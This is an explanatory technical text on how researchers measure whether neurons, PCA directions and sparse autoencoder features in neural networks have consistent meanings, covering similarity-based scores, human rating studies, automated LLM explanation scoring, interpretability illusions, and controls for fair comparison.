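The definition of one input depends on the model. In a language model, each token has its own score, but a reader needs the surrounding words to interpret it, so researchers show a whole passage with the scores marked. In a convolutional network, a channel has an activation at every position in the image, and Klindt and colleagues average these into one number per image. An image with a small object that activates the channel strongly in one corner can therefore rank below an image with a texture that activates it weakly everywhere.

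### Dot product or cosine similarity

Inputs can also be ranked by cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(v, a) = \frac{v \cdot a}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert a \rVert}$$

Ranking inputs by cosine similarity can give a different order from ranking them by dot product, because cosine similarity divides by the length of each input's activation vector. It also divides by the direction's length, but that is the same for every input and doesn't change the order. For the direction (1, 0, 0), inputs with activation vectors (10, 10, 0) and (3, 0, 0) have dot products of 10 and 3 but cosine similarities of 0.71 and 1, so the order reverses.

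The dot product measures how strongly an input activates the direction, while cosine similarity measures how closely the whole activation vector points along it, regardless of strength. For a neuron, ranking by dot product is ranking by activation, which is what "top-activating" normally means. Under cosine similarity, an input with activations (0.01, 0, 0) would tie for first place on neuron 1, although the neuron barely responds to it. Ranking by dot product instead puts an input with activations (100, 100, 100) above all the others on all three neurons, even though it is not specific to any of them.

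PCA subtracts the average activation vector, which can change how inputs rank by cosine similarity but not by dot product. The subtraction shifts every input's dot product with a given direction by the same amount, but it changes the vectors' lengths and angles. A fair comparison therefore has to rank inputs the same way for neurons and directions. Klindt and colleagues use k-means to group images by cosine similarity, then rank the images for each resulting direction by dot product, so the top images are not necessarily the most typical members of the cluster.

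### Asking people

The most direct way to decide whether the top inputs share a meaning is to ask a person. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Monosemanticity* for the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One author rated neurons and sparse autoencoder features without knowing which were which. His ratings reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the inputs and the direction's effect on the model's predictions. He rated samples from 11 equal intervals between zero and the highest activation, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning at its highest activations and several at lower ones. He rated 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. Few human ratings bear so directly on MLP neurons, but these all come from one person.

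With two raters, one can check whether they agree. Barez and colleagues suggest Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic. Kappa corrects the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, for the rate expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two raters each call 80% of directions consistent, and they agree on 80% of the directions. If they had answered independently, they would have agreed on 68% ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), so kappa is only $0.12 / 0.32 \approx 0.38$.

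Other tests have right and wrong answers, such as the odd-one-out task, in which people look for an "intruder" among the examples. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists this task among the common ways to test interpretability. With four top inputs and one random input, a random guess is right 20% of the time. But people can find the intruder even when the direction has more than one meaning. If the top inputs are two cats and two cars and the intruder is a teapot, most people will pick the teapot, because it is the only object without a partner.

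The main dataset of human judgments for image models uses a two-choice task. Participants see nine images that strongly activate a unit (a channel or a neuron) and nine that weakly activate it, and choose which of two new images activates it more. The unit's score is the share of correct choices, and random guessing gives 50%. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) released more than 130,000 of these responses, which cover 767 units from nine models, with about 30 participants per unit. They cost at least $12,000 to collect.

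This task measures whether people can predict a unit's behaviour, which is not quite the same as whether the unit has one meaning. A unit with two clear meanings can get a high score, because someone who sees both cats and cars among the nine strongly activating images can still pick a new cat over a new landscape.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected over 15,000 responses on six vision transformers. It tested separately whether people could tell where in a picture a feature activates and what the feature represents. Both tests led to the same conclusion about which models were more interpretable, so that conclusion does not depend on one task.

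Human ratings are noisy and expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) describes a planned crowdsourced study with an expected error of 20–25% in its estimated correlations, even with three raters per input and 180 inputs per neuron. At about $2.20 for each pair of a neuron and an explanation, rating one explanation per neuron in a layer with 10,000 neurons would cost about $22,000. Most large comparisons therefore use automated measures.

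### Average similarity

An automated measure for images needs a function $\mathrm{sim}(x, y)$ that gives two images a high value if they are alike. Usually this function relies on an embedding model, a separate network that turns each image into a vector, so that similar images get similar vectors. Klindt and colleagues define their Interpretability Index as the average similarity between the top $M = 5$ images. Over all distinct pairs, this is

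$$\mathrm{II}(v) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{j<k} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k)$$

(The formula printed in their paper also counts each image's similarity to itself and divides by $M$ instead of the number of pairs. This changes the scale but not which direction scores higher.)

Suppose a direction's top four inputs are two cats and two cars, with a similarity of 0.8 between images of the same kind and 0.2 between a cat and a car. There are six pairs. The cat pair and the car pair have a similarity of 0.8, and the other four pairs have 0.2, so the average is

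$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.2}{6} = 0.4$$

Four cats would score 0.8, and four unrelated images would score 0.2. Three cats and a car would score 0.5, and two cats and two cars would score 0.4, so the first wrong image lowers the score by 0.3 and the second by only 0.1. Five cats and five cars would score 0.47, although the mix is the same as with two of each, so scores based on different numbers of top inputs are not comparable.

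Different sets of examples can also have the same middling average for different reasons. Four different animals, with a similarity of 0.4 between each pair, would score the same as the two cats and two cars, but only the animals share a broad meaning. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) therefore measures separately how clear the common theme is ("clarity") and whether the examples fall into several distinct groups ("polysemanticity"). Its user studies compared both measures with people's perceptions.

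Klindt and colleagues mostly measure similarity with LPIPS, which passes both images through an older image classifier and compares the network's internal responses. To validate it, they used LPIPS to do the two-choice task, picking whichever new image was closest to one of the nine strongly activating ones, and checked how well it predicted people's choices. They scored this with AUC, the probability that the measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC reached 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet50, a convolutional network, but was lower in later layers. They therefore restricted the rest of their analysis of this network to an early layer, where k-means directions scored higher than single channels.

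That is fairly weak support, because an AUC of 0.71 is well short of perfect and applies to LPIPS in a two-choice task, not to the average similarity of five images. Klindt and colleagues considered using accuracy on the two-choice task as their main measure, but decided against it because accuracy was often at or near 100%, too high to distinguish good directions from better ones.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

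Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the two-choice task itself. Call the strongly activating images $E^+$, the weakly activating images $E^-$, and the two new images $q^+$ and $q^-$. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between image $q$ and the images in $E$. The correct choice is easy when $q^+$ resembles $E^+$ more than $E^-$ and $q^-$ does not:

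$$D = \big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)\big]$$

The score is the average, over 20 such tasks, of an estimated probability of choosing correctly:

$$\mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D_i/0.16}}$$

They fitted only one number to human data, the constant 0.16, using 5% of the units. They must have divided by it, although their paper prints it as a multiplier, because multiplying would cap scores at 0.66 and the reported scores go up to 0.99.

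This score is much better validated than the Interpretability Index. Its correlation with human scores across the 767 units was 0.80. Because each human score comes from only about 30 choices, even a perfect measure would have reached about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to pick the most and least interpretable of the untested units, then ran the human experiment on them with 236 participants and found a correlation of 0.85.

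Much of this success is due to DreamSim, a newer similarity function that its developers tuned to human judgments of similarity. With LPIPS instead, the correlation for individual units fell to 0.50. But when Zimmermann and colleagues compared the averages of whole models, LPIPS did about as well as DreamSim, with correlations around 0.98, because errors on individual units largely cancel out in an average. This is somewhat reassuring for comparisons between neurons and low-rank directions, which also use averages. But errors cancel only if the measure doesn't favour one of the groups, and we can't check this with the human data, which cover only single channels and neurons, not mixed directions.

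Like the two-choice task, this score can be high even when a direction has two meanings. Suppose $E^+$ is half cats and half cars, $q^+$ is a cat, and images of different kinds have a similarity of 0.2. Then $D = 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, and the estimated probability is 0.87. If $E^+$ contains only cats, $D$ is 0.6 and the probability is 0.98. This gap is small, whereas the average similarity of four cats was twice that of the mixture. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the average unit scored between about 0.80 and 0.91 in each of 835 models, so 0.87 would not stand out as a sign of polysemanticity.

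### Weighting by activation

A fixed number of top images suits some directions better than others, because one may respond to five images in the sample and another to five thousand. Pach and colleagues avoid choosing a number. Their MonoSemanticity score uses every image, but gives more weight to pairs in which both images score highly. They first rescale a direction's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With $w_n$ as the rescaled score of image $n$, the measure is

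$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} w_n w_m\, \mathrm{sim}(x_n, x_m)}{\sum_{n \neq m} w_n w_m}$$

(The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. A direction that responds to only a few images would then score close to zero, but such directions get scores of up to 1.00 in the paper, which suggests that the calculation used the total weight.)

If the two cats and two cars all have a weight of 1, the score is 0.4, as before. If the cats have a weight of 1 and the cars only 0.1, the score rises to 0.63 because the cat pair counts far more than the other pairs.

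To validate the score, Pach and colleagues showed 71 people a total of 1,000 pairs of image sets. Each set contained the 16 top images of one neuron or sparse autoencoder feature, and people chose which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority of three answers agreed with the score for 79% of pairs. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 90% when they differed by 0.8 or more. The researchers deliberately included many pairs with large differences, so overall agreement would probably be lower for randomly chosen pairs. Still, people in this study judged almost exactly what matters here, whether the top inputs look like one thing, which the two-choice task does not test.

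The weighting causes a problem for directions that are active on almost every input. Pach and colleagues took activations from the residual stream and final output of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, not from its MLP neurons. When a coordinate's values are spread around an average, as they typically are in a residual stream, the rescaling gives an ordinary image a weight of around 0.5. Thousands of ordinary images then outweigh the few at the top, and the score approaches the average similarity of the whole dataset. This probably explains why the original coordinates all scored nearly the same, 0.0135 on average with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. Sparse autoencoder features, which are zero for most images, scored higher on average. Values along a PCA direction are also spread around an average, so this measure could rate the direction as inconsistent even if its top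 16 images were all cats.

### What the embedding model decides

The original CLIP coordinates scored an average of about 0.01 when Pach and colleagues measured similarity with DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, and 0.48 when they used a smaller version of CLIP. The images and activations were the same, but the two embedding models assign different similarity scores to unrelated images. A score of 0.5 could therefore be excellent under DINOv2 but ordinary under the smaller CLIP, so only scores from the same embedding model are comparable.

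The score also depends on which kinds of similarity the embedding model captures. Suppose a direction responds to round things, and its top images are a clock, an orange, a wheel and a coin. A model trained to tell objects apart may give each pair a similarity of 0.2, and the direction will score no better than one with four unrelated images. Klindt and colleagues therefore tried three measures of similarity: average colour, LPIPS, and whether two images have the same category label. The label measure gives images from different categories zero similarity, even if they share a shape or texture.

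The same problem affects text. If a direction responds to plural nouns, its top passages might be about law, cooking and football. An embedding model that represents topic will give these passages dissimilar embeddings, even though the direction has a clear grammatical meaning. If PCA directions tend to follow broad topics while neurons tend to detect particular words or grammatical roles, a topic-based measure will therefore favour PCA directions even if they are no more consistent than neurons.

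High similarity also doesn't show which shared property the direction responds to. Four photographs of dogs on grass are very similar, but the direction may respond to the grass rather than the dogs. To find out, one has to test it on photographs of dogs indoors and of grass without dogs.

### Automated scores for text

For language models, most researchers have a second language model describe the direction in words, and then test the description. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this approach for the neurons of GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues used a version of it as follows:

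1. They rescaled the direction's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and gave GPT-4 five of the top 20 fragments, with the activation of every token.
2. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what activates the direction.
3. GPT-3.5 read the explanation and predicted the activation of every token in ten other fragments, five of them highly activating and five random.
4. The score was the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{s}_t$ and the true ones $s_t$ over these 640 tokens.

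Written out, with bars for averages, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(\hat{s}_t - \bar{\hat{s}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (\hat{s}_t - \bar{\hat{s}})^2}}$$

It is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for useless ones.

The score depends heavily on which text fragments are used in the test. Random fragments would be the fairest choice, but most directions are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain no strong activations. Adding the fragments with the strongest activations solves this but makes the test easier, because the second model then mainly has to distinguish large activations from zero. Cunningham and colleagues found much lower scores with random fragments alone. Bricken and colleagues drew half of their examples from across the whole range of activations, which also tests whether the explanation holds for weaker ones.

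An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" covers every activating case (high recall) but also many others (low precision), while "*stop* after *don't*" covers only activating cases (high precision) but misses those after "won't" (low recall). According to EleutherAI, scoring by predicted activations favours explanations that are too broad, probably because a small test sample contains few of the other uses of "stop" that would show the broad explanation is wrong.

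*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced cheaper tests that replace predicted activations with yes-or-no questions. In "detection", a language model reads the explanation and judges which passages activate the direction. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. Using both tests helps expose explanations that name the right word but ignore its context, because these can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that detection and open-source models together cut the cost about 150-fold, and says that this system and the original one dominate current practice.

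Evidence that these scores reflect good explanations is mixed. Bills and colleagues found that people preferred the explanations that scored well, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, recount. They also tried a stricter test, in which they replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change with predicted activations}}{\text{average change with the neuron fixed at its mean}}$$

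An explanation scores 1 if the replacement makes no difference to the output, and 0 if it preserves the output no better than using the neuron's mean activation would. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then checked whether the neurons activated on all the texts that matched their explanations and on no others. It found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

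None of these checks tests whether a direction has a single meaning, because an explanation can list several. Cunningham and colleagues show the first five features from a sparse autoencoder they trained on the residual stream of a small Pythia model. The highest score of the five, 0.57, went to a feature that GPT-4 described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. A feature for legal terms and court cases, which sounds far more coherent, scored 0.19. Using such a score as evidence that a direction has one meaning also requires checking whether the explanation describes one thing.

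A low score can also reflect the limits of the model that writes the explanation. Cunningham and colleagues note that the language models of 2023 sometimes missed patterns that depend on the previous or next token. A stronger model can raise the same direction's score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices about the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in these scores. Comparing a neuron's score from one paper with a PCA direction's score from another therefore gives very little evidence about which is more interpretable.

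## What can make a meaningless direction look consistent?

A direction can pass the sampled-input test even when there is no reason to think it is meaningful. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried the test on random directions, and people found a shared pattern in the top sentences 82% of the time, compared with 80% for the model's own coordinates. A high consistency score is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningful until researchers have ruled out other explanations.

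### Patterns from the dataset

BERT is a language model from 2018 that turns text into vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave it 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took one vector of 768 numbers from the final layer, at a marker that BERT places before the text. They call these 768 numbers neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP layer.

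On the Quora questions, the top sentences for coordinate 221 ask about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, they open with a date and recount an event. In the novels, they describe somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have labeled the coordinate confidently, with no hint of the other two patterns.

Two people looked at each of 87 sets of ten sentences to see how common this is. They knew which dataset each set came from but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

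| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences that fitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring on a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top-scoring on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

With so few sets, the experiment could have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points between coordinates and random directions. There is also little reason to expect residual stream coordinates to beat random directions, since no nonlinearity acts on them one by one. So although the experiment shows that people readily find patterns in the top inputs of random directions, it doesn't show that MLP neurons are no better than random.

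A meaningless direction can look consistent in large part because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so sentences that resemble a top-scoring one tend to score highly too. Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 topics with 100 sentences each. On a random direction, the topics' average scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and sentences within a topic vary by only 0.1. The highest-scoring topic then averages about 3.2, about 0.3 above the next, so all ten top sentences usually come from that topic. In another dataset, a different topic scores highest on the same direction, so the direction gets a different label. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could tell their four sources apart with high accuracy, which fits this explanation.

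A few unusual sentences also appear repeatedly among the top activations. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates, and the most distant 1% of Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or even 10%. The people judging the sentences also differed in how many patterns they found, with one recording 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

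The remedy is to test on several datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 common tokens, sorted sentences into five groups by their score on each coordinate, and checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of coordinate-token pairs. It happened for 23–30% of them in any single dataset and for 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce a steady trend in all four datasets far less often than that, so some directions do have a meaning that holds across datasets. However, most of the relationships found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

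### Patterns from the text itself

A second dataset doesn't help when the pattern is present in all text. For example, words recur in any text, and even an untrained network turns the same word into a similar vector each time. If one occurrence of "tasks" scores highly on a direction, other occurrences probably will too. The top inputs then all contain "tasks", making the direction look perfectly consistent.

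*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to versions with random weights. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B generated explanations of the features and performed the fuzzing test. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest models.

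They also ran a version in which every occurrence of a word got a new random vector. Its scores were close to what guessing would give, even though the rest of the network was fully trained. The untrained networks' good scores therefore seem to depend on each word having the same vector every time it appears.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a similar comparison between the trained one-billion-parameter Pythia model and a version with random weights. Explanation scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. Simple classifiers that used the residual stream directly were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the random one, so random weights preserve a lot of information about the text.

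Heap and colleagues could still separate the two kinds of network by asking how many different tokens a feature responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of trained networks but tended to stay low in random ones. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

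Trained and random networks also differ on a measure that depends on more than individual tokens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on transformers that read chess moves. Sparse autoencoder features from a trained network reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a random network. But one early layer scored 0.52 largely because many pieces were still on their starting squares. When the researchers excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

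The evidence for MLP activations comes from a much smaller model. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and trained a new sparse autoencoder on its MLP layer. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Explanation scores did separate the trained network from the random one in this case, as Heap and colleagues point out. Their own results for larger models concern the residual stream, so they don't show whether the overlap extends to MLP neurons or PCA directions.

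Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept every direction in the autoencoder's dictionary at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The features averaged 88% on a detection test, compared with 90% for an ordinary autoencoder and 50% for guessing.

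This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, so training can still change it a lot. They also trained the encoder, which computes each feature's activation, as usual. Freezing the encoder at random values is closer to scoring inputs on random directions. When they did this, only about 30% of features scored above 70%, though that is still a lot of readable features for a random encoder.

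### The top of the range is not the whole range

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on inputs about law and 5 on inputs about each of cooking, football and chemistry, and the four topics are equally common. Its top-activating inputs are all about law, but three quarters of the inputs that activate it are about something else. Because the layer adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, law accounts for only 10/25, or 40%, of the neuron's total contribution.

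Bricken and colleagues rated neurons and sparse autoencoder features using examples from 11 levels of activation, not just the highest. The median neuron in their MLP layer scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and they considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

A direction with a single meaning can still look inconsistent at low activations. One of Bricken and colleagues' features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. When its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic. When it is barely active, only 25% are, though that is still almost 200 times Arabic's overall share. They suggest that a feature could be less specific at low activations because its learned direction is at a slight angle to the right one.

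The same drift occurs in image models. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) automatically labelled channels of two convolutional networks. The labels fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations well, but images from the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different things. Colour labels remained more accurate than labels for more complex concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found a similar effect when it lowered the activation threshold, and concluded that neurons recognise different concepts at different activation levels.

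Some of this drift occurs only because rare concepts run out of examples, as they can in a top-20 list. If 0.2% of the images contain a violin, at least 80% of the top 1% must show something else, even for a channel that detects violins perfectly. Sampling at equal steps of activation largely avoids this problem, because every image that activates such a channel well above zero would contain a violin.

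According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), asking people whether an explanation fits the top-activating inputs measures only recall, so an explanation as broad as "English text" would pass for most directions in a language model. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore measures how well an explanation correlates with activation over all inputs.

Using the whole range can count against PCA directions, as the MonoSemanticity score can, because ordinary inputs fill a PCA direction's middle levels, whereas a ReLU neuron is exactly zero for many of these inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set negative scores to zero for their random directions, but this affects only half of the scores if they are spread evenly around zero. Reporting consistency at each level separately, for both neurons and PCA directions, is fairer than averaging over the whole range.

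### The best of many candidates

Take 5,000 equally meaningless directions whose consistency scores differ only by luck. Call 4,000 of them "neurons" and the other 1,000 "components". Each of the 5,000 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the best direction is a neuron with probability

$$\frac{4000}{4000 + 1000} = 80\%$$

The size of the gap depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 4,000 directions will score about 0.86 on average, the best of 1,000 about 0.82, and the best of 50 about 0.72. Since a low-rank list is short by definition, this effect favours neurons. It arises whenever researchers choose the best direction for each concept, as Kearney did, or count how many directions pass some threshold. Averaging over all the directions avoids the problem, because the expected average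 is the same for 50 directions as for 4,000.

Testing on new data removes only part of the advantage of choosing the best match from many directions. It removes the part that came from luck with the particular inputs sampled. But the closest of 4,000 random directions to a given concept will usually be closer than the closest of 1,000, and it stays closer on any data. Korznikov and colleagues chose from 73,728 features in Gemma-2-2B. With a frozen random encoder, the best single feature for each concept classified texts with 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for an ordinary autoencoder and 50% for guessing. They attribute such results to the number of features, since some of tens of thousands will match a concept by chance.

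The simplest remedy is to compare equal numbers of features from each method. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, scored 150 from each. Someone with only 50 PCA directions can draw many random sets of 50 neurons and see how often the best neuron in a set beats the best PCA direction.

### Hand-picked examples

Korznikov and colleagues also looked at the best performers among 200 randomly chosen features from each of their partly frozen autoencoders. They found features for future events and deadlines, measurements, and words that express kindness. Any of these would look convincing on its own. If 30% of the features score above 70% even with a random encoder, a sample of 200 would contain about 60 such features to choose from.

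Cunningham and colleagues showed the first five features in their dictionary's arbitrary order rather than picking the best ones. The explanation scores of those five averaged 0.31, while the best two alone averaged 0.56. Bricken and colleagues studied hand-picked features in detail, but they said so and then rated a random sample.

The first few PCA directions aren't typical of the rest, even though nobody picks them by hand. In a sample that mixes web pages with computer code, the first direction may just separate the two, which makes it very easy to label. Later directions are more likely to be nearly tied in variance, which makes PCA's choice of them arbitrary. If a study computes 100 directions, its result should be based on all 100 or on a random sample of them.

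### Controls for a fair comparison

Shi and colleagues distinguish controls by the part of the procedure that each one removes. A comparison between neurons and low-rank directions needs at least these five:

1. Equal numbers. Compare $k$ low-rank directions with $k$ neurons. Since PCA favours high variance, use two sets of neurons: a random one and the $k$ neurons with the highest variance.

2. The same layer and inputs. Take both from the activation vectors of one MLP layer at the same token positions, and rank, sample and score them in the same way.

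3. Random rotations. Rotating the whole activation space at random gives $n$ new axes that contain the same information as the $n$ neurons. If the neurons are more consistent than these axes, the neuron basis is special. Rotating the $k$ low-rank directions within the space they span gives $k$ new directions that explain exactly the same variance. If the originals are more consistent, the method has found good directions and not just a good space. Studies of image models and Goodfire's recent work on neurons also use random directions as a baseline.

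4. Held-out data from a second source. Compute the directions and write the explanations with one kind of text, such as web pages, then test them on another, such as novels. Holding back some of the same web pages is not enough, because they contain the same topics.

5. An untrained network. Repeat the whole procedure, including PCA or NMF, on the same architecture with random weights. The weights should be about as large as the trained ones, because Heap and colleagues found that such networks resembled the trained model more closely than networks with their original starting weights did. If PCA directions score 0.15 higher than neurons in the trained network and 0.14 higher in the random one, almost none of their lead is due to anything the network learned.

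## What did comparisons in language models find?

Since 2023, researchers have compared neurons in language models with several other kinds of direction. Most of these studies used the residual stream or compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, few of which are low-rank. But one project scored both neurons and PCA directions of MLP activations in a very small model. The first 30 or so PCA directions were easy to explain, and the other 2,000 scored about as well as neurons.

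### How neurons score on their own

Bills and colleagues produced the first large set of neuron scores. They had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. More than 1,000 of the explanations (about one in 300) scored 0.8 or above, but the vast majority scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht note that scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply as the model being explained got larger.

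These numbers probably understate how interpretable the neurons are, because people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did and the researchers found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 hadn't understood. Some researchers argued in 2026 that the field has judged neurons by the wrong standard.

But a good score is also weak evidence about what a neuron does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether changing a neuron's activation changed how the model handled the concept named in its explanation, as it should if the neuron represents that concept. It found little or no effect, even for the most confident explanations.

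### Searching for directions that are easy to explain

Bills and colleagues also looked for combinations of neurons that would be easier to explain than single ones. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the search ran as follows:

1. Start with a random direction in layer 10.
2. Have one language model explain it and another predict its activations from the explanation.
3. Hold the predictions fixed and adjust the direction's weights so that its real activations match them better.
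4. Write a new explanation for the adjusted direction and repeat.

The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. That is better than about 98.5% of neurons.

So a layer can contain directions that are far easier to explain than its typical neuron. However, this search optimised the same score that it reported. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so a direction has 6,400 adjustable weights, which is enough to fit almost any explanation on a few hundred tokens. If the explanation is "legal terms", the search will find a direction that detects legal terms, whether or not the model uses that direction. A high score therefore means little unless the direction also scores highly on text that the search didn't use.

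Unlike this search, PCA chooses directions without reference to explanations, so an interpretable PCA direction would be more surprising, and better evidence about the model, than one found by the search. The existence of interpretable directions is no reason to expect PCA to find them.

### Neurons against a longer list

Bricken and colleagues chose directions without reference to explanations, by training sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. One of the layer's 512 neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. In blind ratings, the autoencoder features were far easier to interpret than the neurons.

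This is good evidence that directions in MLP activations can have more consistent meanings than neurons, but much weaker evidence that low-rank directions do. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight per neuron, and the smallest they trained had 512, one per neuron. A list of 50 directions would leave out most of those features.

They also give a reason why neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and the same reason limits what any choice of directions can achieve. Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Language models are trained to minimise a loss that equals $\ln m$ when the model splits its probability evenly among $m$ tokens, one of which is correct.

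If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\ln 1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got neurons that were hard to interpret.

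In this example, the activation is identical for A and B. PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders all work from the activations, so none of them could separate the two features. When polysemanticity has this cause, looking for better directions in the same layer doesn't help.

### Detecting a known concept

Kearney began with a list of linguistic concepts and looked for the direction that best detected each one. The tokens came from the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts. Where possible, Kearney matched tokens with and without a concept for identity and position, so that a direction couldn't score well just by recognising one common word. Kearney used half of the tokens to set the threshold for each direction and the other half to test it.

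The table gives the percent accuracy of the best direction in each set. All figures are for the residual stream after layer 5's attention, where it enters that layer's MLP. The last row is the average over these seven concepts and four others.

| Concept | Neurons' read directions | Neurons' write directions | Residual stream coordinates | Singular vectors of the residual stream | Singular vectors of the read weights |
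|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an earlier token | 94 | 87 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Plural noun | 90 | 88 | 71 | 74 | 66 |
| Past tense verb | 87 | 88 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| Last token in a word | 82 | 77 | 74 | 63 | 62 |
| In a noun phrase | 80 | 68 | 68 | 64 | 64 |
| Third to last token in a sentence | 64 | 62 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Noun subject | 62 | 53 | 56 | 54 | 55 |
| Average of 11 concepts | 78 | 71 | 66 | 64 | 63 |

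Kearney didn't record MLP activations, but the first column is close to a test of neurons. At this point in the model, the dot product with a neuron's read direction is the neuron's value just before the nonlinearity, apart from normalisation and a constant. The singular vectors come from the residual stream, so the table shows neurons doing better than PCA-like directions from a different space. PCA directions of the MLP activations might have done better or worse.

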